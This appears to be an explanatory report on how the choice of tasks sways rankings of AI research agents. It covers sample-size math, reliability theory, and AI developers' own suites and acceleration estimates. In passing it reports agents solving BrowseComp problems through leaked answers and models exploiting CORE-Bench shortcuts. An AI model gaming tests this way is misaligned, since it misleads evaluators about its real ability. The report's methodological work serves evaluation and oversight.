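A researcher who tries several task lists and reports one can easily find a different winner. If each random list of ten tasks has a 24.7% chance of producing a different winner, the chance that at least one does is 57% with three lists and 94% with ten. That winner might not be the researcher's own method.

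These percentages can't be applied directly to research agents, because the rate depends on how close the leading competitors are and how much the gaps between them vary from task to task. Omi and colleagues report that the strongest algorithms were often close overall but differed greatly between environments. Some research suites also have close leaders and gaps that vary widely by task. On MLS-Bench, Claude leads Gemini by 1.2 points, while the gap between them on a single task varies by roughly 30 points.

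### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues made the same point five years earlier in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). They took published or newly collected scores from four suites and ranked the same models on different subsets of the tasks.

- SuperGLUE has eight language tasks. Among the 70 ways to choose four of them, six different models came first out of more than 55. Nearly 60 different orders appeared in the top three places.
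- The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark has 19 image tasks in three categories. The three categories each put a different one of the 32 models first. Rankings on single tasks had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and some were negative.
- Long Range Arena tests how models handle long inputs. The overall winner was not the best model on any of the five single tasks that the paper lists.
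- RL Unplugged includes 46 Atari games. The ranking of seven algorithms on a single game had an average tau of about 0.49 with their ranking by median score.

Counting winners is less informative than measuring how often the winner changes. Six winners among 70 lists could mean that one model won 65 times or that the six won about equally often. Omi and colleagues' percentages avoid this problem. Many of the SuperGLUE models were also variations on the same design, so some winners may have been nearly equally good.

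Dehghani and colleagues used these results to argue that a research community helps pick the winning method when it settles on a standard set of tasks. Reviewers ask for results on the familiar benchmarks, so new methods have to do well there to be published. A method that does well attracts more researchers, who improve it further by tuning it and building on it. A different method might have improved as much with the same attention.

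Dehghani and colleagues give the example of GLUE, an earlier set of eight language tasks. Seven of them ask a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This suits Transformers, the design behind current language models, because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. The researchers suggest that other equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged different designs, such as convolutional networks.

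The experiments show that rankings depend on the tasks, but not that the field would have developed differently with other tasks. A method favoured by one benchmark may also succeed because it works well in practice. Dehghani and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning, and they want researchers to notice the bias rather than abandon the benchmarks.

### A subset overlaps the list it is compared with

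As with MLE-bench Lite, the tasks in a subset also count towards the full ranking, so subsampling makes rankings look more stable than they are. Overlap produces agreement even when there is nothing to measure. If all agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the correlation between an agent's average on *k* tasks and its average on all *n* would be √(*k*/*n*). The expected Kendall's tau would be about

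- (2/π) × arcsin(√(*k*/*n*))

For a subset with half of the tasks, this gives a tau of 0.5, so the subset and the full suite would order 75% of pairs the same way by luck alone. An evaluator can use that tau as a baseline when judging a reported one.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports results for 1,000 random subsets at each of three sizes, drawn from 899 knowledge questions that do not test AI research. The table compares those for the top ten models with the floor.

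| Share of questions drawn | Tau expected from overlap alone | Reported tau | Draws that keep the same leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.89 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 100% |

The reported agreement is well above the floor, so most of the models' order is not due to luck. But a tau of 0.97 from 90% of the questions is much weaker evidence of a stable order than it looks. Even with 899 questions, two models' scores must differ by about 2 percentage points for the difference to be statistically clear.

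The teamwork benchmark from Wu and colleagues shows how overlap can make a short list of tasks look better than a longer one. Random lists of 40 tasks had an average tau of 0.88 with the full score, which includes those tasks. The tau between the 160 public tasks and the 80 private ones, which don't overlap, was only 0.84. The two figures cover slightly different sets of models, but if overlap made no difference, the 80 private tasks should have had a higher tau than the lists of 40.

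Comparing subsets with the full list also treats the full list as the truth, although it is one draw from the tasks that the curators could have written. It is more useful to ask how often a second suite of the same length would have a different winner. The average gap between two agents on the second suite would differ from the gap on the first with a standard deviation of *σ* × √(2/*n*). Setting this equal to the subsampling formula gives *k* = *n*/3, so the winner should change in random subsets a third as long as the suite roughly as often as it would in a second suite.

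A third of the 57 datasets used by Omi and colleagues is 19. Lists of 20 datasets had another winner 15.5% of the time, so a second collection of 57 similar datasets might have a different winner about 15% of the time. A third of MLRC-Bench's seven tasks is between two and three, and 66% of the three-task lists had another winner, so a second set of seven similar tasks would be more likely than not to put another agent first. Both estimates are rough, because the formulas work best for plain averages over many tasks and assume that the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

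### Tasks from outside the list

Competitions with a hidden test set show what happens when the tasks are new. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to build AI agents that help with maintaining industrial equipment rather than with AI research. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios while they worked. The organizers then took each team's submission that scored best on the public scenarios and ran it on 11 hidden scenarios about kinds of equipment the teams had not seen.

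| | Planning track | Execution track |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Spearman's rho between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Public rank did not predict hidden rank in the execution track. The public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5 on the hidden scenarios, while two teams that scored 45.5 on the public scenarios rose to 63.6.

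Chance could explain much of this. If every team had a 55% chance on each scenario, a team's score on 11 scenarios would have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of 21 points. The leader's fall of 27 points would not be unusual. The correlation is also uncertain because there were only 13 teams. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) report a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* and treat the execution result as only suggestive.

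The competition's results also can't be used to separate chance from two other causes. The organizers picked each team's best public submission, so the winner's curse applies to the public scores. The hidden scenarios covered different equipment, so some agents may have been worse at that kind of work. In planning, where public and hidden ranks agreed fairly well, the average score still fell by 11 points.

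*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three tests that separate these causes better. The easiest test splits a suite at random, ranks agents on one part and checks whether the order holds on the other. This removes the overlap, but both parts come from the same curators, so the paper considers a pass uninformative but a failure strong evidence against the ranking. A harder test ranks agents on all kinds of task except one and checks whether the order holds on the kind left out. The third rewords the tasks without changing what they require, for example by renaming a machine.

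Omi and colleagues ran a version of the second test. They grouped their 57 datasets by who or what had produced the recordings, such as people, scripted controllers or trained programs, and ranked the algorithms separately on each of the five groups. The average tau between the rankings of two groups was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. ACT ranked first on recordings of people, BCQ on those of scripted controllers, and Decision Transformer on those of programs that imitate others.

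Random draws mix these sources together, so they don't capture the extra disagreement that appears when the next set of tasks comes from a different source. The same applies to research suites. Redrawing RE-Bench's tasks, for example, would not show how the agents rank on robotics or vision.

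## How many tasks does a stable ranking need?

Redrawing tasks shows how stable a ranking is once every agent has run on the full suite, but a curator who is still planning a suite has to estimate how many tasks will be enough. Published estimates range from 15 tasks per benchmark to more than 3,000, mostly because they concern different claims and agents with larger or smaller gaps in performance.

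### Two agents

Suppose one agent is better than another by an average of *g* on a certain kind of task. On any single task the gap may be larger, smaller or reversed. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the gap from task to task. The average gap over *n* tasks then has a standard error of *s* / √*n*. If that average roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance that the suite puts the two agents in the wrong order is

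- the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *g* × √*n* / *s* standard deviations above its mean

With a gap of *g* = 0.05, *s* = 0.3 and seven tasks, the threshold is 0.05 × √7 / 0.3 = 0.44. The chance of a wrong order is 33%, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above 0.44. The table gives this chance for other gaps and numbers of tasks, with *s* still 0.3.

| True gap | 7 tasks | 20 tasks | 75 tasks | 140 tasks | Tasks needed for the right order 95% of the time |
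|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.10 | 19% | 7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 25 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 23% | 7% | 2% | 98 |
| 0.02 | 43% | 38% | 28% | 22% | 609 |
| 0.01 | 46% | 44% | 39% | 35% | 2,435 |

The last column is 2.71 × *s*² / *g*², so halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed. When the gap is 0.02 or less, a suite of seven tasks gives the right order only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

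An evaluator who wants to show that a lead is statistically significant needs even more tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap of *g* 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal. The number is 7.85 × *s*² / *g*², which is 283 tasks for a gap of 0.05 and an *s* of 0.3. Miller's own example, with a gap of 3 percentage points and an *s* of 1/3, requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. That is feasible for short questions, but a thousand competitions with MLE-bench's 24-hour limit would take up to 24,000 GPU-hours for one pass by one agent.

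### Estimating *s* from real results

An evaluator can estimate *s* from the per-task scores of two earlier agents by subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and taking the standard deviation of the differences. This estimate includes random variation between runs, which averaging over repeated runs reduces.

*OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests game programming rather than AI research, reports enough data to calculate *s* for 78 pairs of models. Each of its 13 models attempted all 84 tasks 16 times. The smallest gap that the suite can reliably detect is 9.2 percentage points for the median pair and ranges from 6.2 to 11.7 points across all pairs. Solving Miller's formula for *s* gives 0.092 × √84 / 2.80 = 0.30 for the median pair, with a range of 0.20 to 0.38. The 2-point threshold for the 899 questions in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* implies an *s* of about 0.31.

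An *s* of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable starting guess, but *s* can be very different for suites with graded scores. The next table puts all scores on a scale where 1 is the human result or full marks. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tests agents on research in sciences such as astronomy and chemistry, and the table includes eight of its tasks.

| Suite and agents | Tasks | Average gap | *s* | Tasks needed for the right order 95% of the time |
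|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench, Gemini over GPT-4o with AI ideas | 7 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 15 |
| MLRC-Bench, Gemini over Claude | 7 | 0.145 | 0.41 | 22 |
| MLS-Bench, Claude over Gemini | 140 | 0.012 | about 0.3 | about 1,700 |
| ResearchClawBench, Claude Code over Codex CLI | 8 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 18 |

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the gap relative to *s*. Gemini's average lead over Claude on MLRC-Bench is more than six times its lead over GPT-4o with AI ideas, but the lead over Claude takes more tasks to confirm because it varies so much from task to task. Some values of *s* on MLRC-Bench are small because most agents score close to zero on most tasks.

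The counts in the last column are probably too low because they treat the observed lead as the true one, and the winner's curse tends to inflate the observed lead. An *s* estimated from seven tasks is also very uncertain. Even if the gaps followed a normal distribution, the true *s* could be from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, so the number of tasks needed for Gemini and Claude, estimated at 22, could be as low as 9 or as high as 106.

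### Where the formula fails

The formula ignores ties, which are common in short suites with pass/fail scoring. Suppose only agent A passes on 10% of tasks, only agent B passes on 5%, and they tie on the rest. The gap is 0.05 and *s* is 0.38, so the formula gives a 37% chance of the wrong order with seven tasks. Calculated exactly, B leads in 17% of seven-task suites, A leads in 41%, and they tie in 42%. The formula is about right only if half of the ties count as errors.

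The formula can be badly wrong when an agent's advantage comes from rare, large wins. Suppose agent A scores 0.05 less than agent B on 95% of tasks and 1.95 more on the other 5%. A is better by 0.05 on average, and the formula gives B a 38% chance of leading on seven tasks. B's actual chance is 70%, because that is how often a seven-task suite contains none of the tasks A wins. This error is most likely in suites that don't cap normalized scores.

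On four AIRS-Bench tasks, the agent in *AIRA_2* beats a Greedy agent running GPT-5 by between 0.17 and 0.71, with an *s* of about 0.23, so a few such tasks would be enough to rank the two. The worst case is a fifth task, where a perfect run makes the normalized gap infinite and *s* undefined.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using confidence intervals based on the normal distribution for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. Every AI research suite discussed so far is that small. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly in the paper's tests, while Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical methods were much more reliable.

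### Tasks that share a source

The formula also counts every task as a separate draw. Tasks built from the same data set, template or software project may give similar results and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this loss of information on two benchmarks outside AI research.

GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics problems, with many variants of each template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The textbook rule is that *n* tasks in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, are worth

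- *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent tasks. The correlation between variants of a template was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13. Qiu found that the rule needs a further correction when a suite uses up a large share of the available sources, as small suites often do.

The loss was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. The correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects were as informative as about 26 tasks drawn at random, and forty tasks spread over eight projects had no loss. Results from three earlier submissions were enough to predict the loss for a typical new one, so a curator who has a few agents' results can plan the next suite without new runs.

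In OpenGameEval, the 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, but the correlation between tasks in the same world was zero, so whether a shared source matters has to be checked. In AIRS-Bench, four of the 20 tasks use the QM9 molecule data. If the correlation between those four were 0.5, they would count as 1.6 independent tasks. A ranking depends on how the gaps between systems' scores correlate across tasks, and that correlation may be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves.

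*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) argues that adding similar tasks does not stabilize a ranking. That is true of GSM-Symbolic, where nearly all the new information comes from new templates. The paper also treats different winners on different subsets of tasks as a sign that the tasks are not independent. This part of the argument is weaker, because closely matched agents often change places even when every task is independent.

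### More than two agents

A full ranking is correct only if every pair of neighbours is in the right order, so the number of tasks needed depends on the closest pair. Suppose five agents have true averages of 0.60, 0.58, 0.45, 0.44 and 0.25, and *s* is 0.3 for every pair. The next table shows roughly how many tasks are needed for at least a 95% chance of getting each claim right.

| Claim | Smallest gap that matters | Tasks needed |
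|---|---|---|
| The fifth agent is the worst | 0.19 | 10 |
| The first two are better than the other three | 0.13 | 23 |
| The first agent is the best | 0.02 | 610 |
| All five are in the right order | 0.01 | 2,450 |

With 23 tasks, an evaluator can identify the top group. Naming the winner takes more than 25 times as many.

When one model is clearly ahead, it can take fewer tasks to identify the leader than to rank the other models. *DiffSpot* (2026) tests 13 models on spotting differences between screenshots of web pages, which is not AI research. In random draws of 390 of its 3,900 items, the same model came first at least 99.5% of the time. The order of all 13 models closely matched the order on the full set (a tau of 0.95 or more in nearly all draws) only when the draws had 3,120 items. Even that agreement is partly due to overlap, because those draws contain 80% of the full set.

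*fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of models that classify brain signals, shows that a ranking from a few tasks can correlate highly with the full ranking even when most pairs of models are not reliably ordered. Rankings of ten models on random sets of five tasks had a median rho of 0.92 with the ranking on all 22 tasks, with a range of 0.67 to 0.99. But the median number of pairs with a statistically significant difference on five tasks was only 2 of 45. On all 22 tasks it was 15, so the order of the other 30 pairs remains uncertain.

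### Splitting scores into parts

Generalizability theory, which comes from psychological testing, replaces the single quantity *s* with several sources of variation. It estimates how much each source contributes to the scores, then classifies each as signal or noise for a particular claim. The source most closely related to *s* is the agent-by-task interaction, the variation that arises because some agents do better on some tasks than their overall level predicts.

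| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In this invented example, A scores 0.1 higher than B on average, and scores on the easy task are 0.4 higher on average than on the hard one. Based on those averages alone, A would score 0.7 on the easy task and 0.3 on the hard one, and B would score 0.6 and 0.2. Each actual score differs from its prediction by 0.1, and these differences are the interaction. The interaction affects the ranking because A's lead would grow with another easy task and shrink with another hard one. Difficulty alone has no effect on the ranking, since both agents attempt the same tasks.

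Let *A* be the variance between agents in their long-run averages, and *I* the variance of the interaction, including luck. On average over pairs of agents, *s*² is 2 × *I*, so an *s* of 0.3 corresponds to an interaction with a standard deviation of 0.21. The reliability of a ranking on *n* tasks is

- *A* / (*A* + *I* / *n*)

Reliability is the share of the variation in agents' scores that is signal rather than noise. *FlavourBench* (2026), a benchmark about cooking, reports a reliability of 0.936 with 534 tasks, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.936 / 0.064 = 14.6. A reliability of 0.90 needs a ratio of 9. Since the ratio grows in proportion to the number of tasks, 534 × 9 / 14.6 = 329 tasks would be enough, which matches the paper's own estimate.

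FlavourBench's leader kept first place in only 46.1% of 5,000 draws of about half the tasks, and the median draw kept four of the original top five agents in the top five. Reliability measures how well a suite separates agents across the whole field, so it can be high even when the order of the top agents depends heavily on which tasks are drawn.

### Agents and their underlying models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies generalizability theory to 22 benchmarks of AI agents, none of which focuses on AI research. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, maintained by a group at Princeton, and include 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, and the paper uses them only to check results that pool several benchmarks.

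The paper distinguishes between ranking agents and ranking the models underneath. For models, the reliability of one benchmark with *t* tasks and *c* scaffolds is

- *M* / (*M* + *MT* / *t* + *MS* / *c* + *E* / (*t* × *c*))

The terms are:

- *M*, the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, which is the signal
- *MT*, the model-by-task interaction, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows
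- *MS*, the model-by-scaffold interaction, which arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and which shrinks only as the number of scaffolds grows
- *E*, everything left over, including luck, which shrinks with both

Adding tasks shrinks *MT* / *t* and *E* / (*t* × *c*) toward zero but does not change *MS* / *c*. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark, so *MS* / *c* can be large there.

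For agents, a good scaffold is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Differences between scaffolds (*S*) and the model-by-scaffold interaction therefore count as signal, and a scaffold-by-task interaction (*ST*) joins the noise:

- (*M* + *S* + *MS*) / (*M* + *S* + *MS* + (*MT* + *ST* + *E*) / *t*)

Every noise term here is divided by the number of tasks, so enough tasks will always make the ranking reliable. The next table gives the median estimates for the nine benchmarks.

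| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (rerunning papers) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis for science) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
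| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Rankings of agents are reliable on all nine benchmarks (0.94 to 0.99), but the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.10, on τ-bench Airline. Online Mind2Web has the least reliable model ranking despite its 300 tasks, because the order of models depends so much on the scaffold.

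The three benchmarks closest to research work are the most reliable for models, but each figure needs a caveat. Every model scores below 10% on SciCode, and the analysis measures ability in log-odds, which stretches small differences near zero. This raises SciCode's reliability. The estimates are also skewed, so their averages (0.82 for CORE-Bench Hard, 0.74 for SciCode and 0.56 for ScienceAgentBench) are lower than their medians. CORE-Bench Hard still includes the 20 tasks in which Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts. If some models consistently find shortcuts, their scores will be reliable but won't show that they are better at rerunning papers.

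The limit of 0.10 also applies to benchmarks that already have at least 33 tasks. The two published values for CORE-Bench Hard imply a reliability of about 0.64 with seven tasks and 0.78 with 20. Adding tasks to a suite as short as RE-Bench could therefore improve its reliability considerably before scaffolds became the main limit.

Reliability, like a rank correlation, depends on how widely the models differ. If the models on CORE-Bench Hard were half as spread out in ability and nothing else changed, *M* would fall to a quarter of its value and reliability would fall from 0.84 to 0.57. A benchmark that could rank the models of two years ago may therefore be unable to rank today's if they are closer in ability.

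Score levels are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and their reliability is close to zero on several. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

### More benchmarks or more tasks

If the claim is about agentic work in general, a single benchmark adds another source of noise, because some models are better at the kind of work it covers. With *b* benchmarks of *t* tasks each, the formula for models becomes

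- *M* / (*M* + *BM* / *b* + *MS* / *c* + *BMS* / (*b* × *c*) + *MT* / (*b* × *t*) + *E* / (*b* × *t* × *c*))

*BM* is the model-by-benchmark interaction, and *BMS* is the part that depends on the benchmark, model and scaffold together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives average estimates of the standard deviations: 0.78 for *M*, 0.52 for *BM*, 0.36 for *MS*, 0.55 for *BMS* and 0.88 for *MT*. The variance *E* is fixed at 3.29. With these values, one scaffold and 126 tasks in total, the formula gives the following.

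| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 14 | 0.73 |

Adding unlimited tasks to the single benchmark would raise its reliability only from 0.45 to 0.46. The paper's own estimates, which account for the uncertainty in each variance, rise from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for all nine with the same number of tasks. The Harbor Index shows a similar pattern. However, the gain depends on which benchmarks an evaluator adds. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best, hurt the pooled ranking more than leaving out any other benchmark.

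The researchers also compared the pooled ranking with the rankings from four other benchmarks. Their estimates of model ability had an average tau of 0.79 with those rankings, against 0.46 for a plain average of the nine scores. Each comparison used 6 to 20 models, and the intervals for all four differences include zero, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

To find how many tasks per benchmark are enough for a stable ranking, they drew random tasks from each of the nine benchmarks, ranked the models on those tasks, and compared the result with the ranking on all tasks. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

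| Tasks per benchmark | Tasks in total | Average rho with the full ranking | Draws with the same leader | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0.79 | 64% | 94% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.89 | 76% | 88% |
| 15 | 135 | 0.93 | 83% | 82% |
| 20 | 180 | 0.95 | 91% | 76% |
| 30 | 270 | 0.98 | 99% | 63% |

Overlap between the sampled tasks and the full list also raises these figures. AssistantBench, for example, has only 33 tasks, so a sample of 30 includes nearly all of them. Even with 30 tasks per benchmark, models rank an average of 2.4 places away from their position in the full ranking.

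### Planning a suite

The published task counts serve different goals. Fifteen tasks per benchmark are enough to roughly preserve the order of 54 models that differ widely in ability. Miller's 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models, and DiffSpot's 3,120 items are enough to fix nearly the whole order of 13. Someone planning a suite can choose the smallest gap that matters, estimate *s* from earlier agents, and then correct for tasks that share a source. If the gap is 0.05 and *s* is 0.3, the suite needs 98 tasks before that correction. If the tasks come in groups of four from the same data set, and gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to 98 × (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 186.

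The calculation also works in reverse for existing suites. The next table assumes unrelated tasks and an *s* of 0.3. It includes *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, mostly about the behaviour of language models. With 40 tasks, it is one of the larger suites that cover a research project from start to finish.

| Suite | Tasks | Smallest gap in the right order 95% of the time | Smallest gap that is significant 80% of the time |
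|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, MLRC-Bench | 7 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| AIRS-Bench, PaperBench | 20 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| FIRE-Bench | 40 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| MLS-Bench | 140 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The top two agents on AIRS-Bench differ by 0.002, which is far below the benchmark's threshold. Confirming a gap that small would take about 61,000 tasks. The third agent leads the fourth by 0.08, and 20 tasks would put two agents that far apart in the right order about 89% of the time. AIRS-Bench is therefore fairly good evidence that the top three are better than the fourth, but not of the order within the top three. All four use the Greedy scaffold, so more tasks would not show whether the models would keep that order in a different scaffold.

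## Do AI developers' own task suites agree about the same model?

AI companies also choose tasks when they judge how well their own models can do AI research. They publish most of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, and in separate reports on risk and research progress. Recent measures from OpenAI and Anthropic all show AI doing more of the companies' research, but the measures differ widely on how much faster the work is going.

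### The suites in the system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) gives four kinds of evidence about the model's ability to work autonomously: a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, two internal AI research suites, and a survey of staff who use the model. The first research suite has six tasks.

| Task | Subject |
|---|---|
| Kernels | Small programs that run on a GPU |
| Time series forecasting | Predicting later values from earlier ones |
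| Text-based reinforcement learning | Training a language model by trial and error |
| LLM training | Code that trains a large language model |
| Quadruped reinforcement learning | Training a controller for a four-legged robot |
| Novel compiler | A program that translates code into a form a computer can run |

The suite has six tasks, one fewer than RE-Bench, so it can reliably rank two models only if they are far apart. Two of the tasks involve reinforcement learning, so a model that is unusually good at it would have an advantage on a third of the suite.

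OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex uses MLE-bench-30, and scores on a set of 30 competitions depend heavily on how many easy ones it includes. Neither company's result is therefore a measure of general research ability, and the two can't be compared.

Comparing results from different system cards can mislead even when the company and the test are the same. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that its safety scores for earlier models may differ slightly from those it published at launch, because it tested the latest versions of those models. Research scores could shift for the same reason, so it is safer to compare two models using scores from the same card.

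Corrections also change the score more in a short suite. Anthropic revised the Claude Opus 4.6 card after finding 11 problems in BrowseComp, a web-search test, that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran the problems, and the agents still solved eight. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, because the test has well over a thousand problems. Losing three successes in a suite of 30 problems would lower the score by 10 points.

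### When models outgrow the tasks

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August 2026, meaning that its models did nearly all the tasks well. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. A forum thread, *wunan's shortform*, also describes an Anthropic system card in which all the AI research tests were close to saturation.

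Anthropic concluded in the Claude Opus 4.8 card that the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. A suite on which both models scored close to the maximum could not support that conclusion, so harder tasks or other evidence would be needed.

Outside evaluators have this problem too. METR tests publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

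Staff surveys don't saturate in the same way, but they have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

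A survey's average can depend on a few extreme answers, just as a suite's average can depend on one task. In the forum thread, the median self-reported gain among heavy users was 2×, but the mean was above 3×.

### One company, many speeds

Anthropic and METR have published several estimates of how much faster Anthropic's work is going. They cover overlapping periods but measure different things.

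| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Code shipped per engineer per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8× |
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Speed of research | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Speed of research | At least 1.5× |
| METR, November 2026 | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
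| METR, November 2026 | Overall judgment of the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2×, possibly 1.3× or 3× |

The first figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is by far the largest, but more code does not mean proportionally more progress. Some of the extra code may matter little, and something else, such as computing power, may limit the work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2×. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2×. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied 1.97×. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it gives readers a different impression from "about 2".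 METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's 1.9× figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure depends on the choice of models as well as tasks. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to about 1.9× and makes a single jump a much less convincing explanation.

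METR's overall range, 1.3× to 3×, is wider than the interval around the benchmark estimate. The interval covers uncertainty in the growth rate of one index, while the overall range also has to allow for the possibility that benchmark scores are a poor guide to research progress. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", and choosing which question to study is rarely well specified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on internal data, surveys and about 15 staff interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders know METR's conclusion and its benchmark estimate, but can't judge whether the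 redacted evidence is consistent with them.

These differences matter most when the best estimates are close to a threshold, because small choices about tasks and models can then decide which side a company reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

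### Samples of real work

Both companies now also measure what AI does in their researchers' daily work. This avoids some problems with curated suites. Researchers bring new tasks every day, so the tasks can get harder as the models improve. The tasks also come from the job itself, so nobody has to guess which ones resemble it. But the company no longer controls which tasks enter the sample.

| | Anthropic R&D Automation Index | OpenAI's success rates |
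|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Internal work records, including Slack messages | Tasks that researchers gave to coding agents |
| What the company measures | How much of the work AI does, on a scale from AL0 to AL5 | Whether the agent succeeded, grouped by how long a person would need |
| Who rates | Anthropic's own models | An AI classifier |
| Tasks left out | Work that left no usable record | Tasks whose outcome was uncertain |
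| Main result | Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026 | Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 |

Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, as Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. The share at AL4 had been 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

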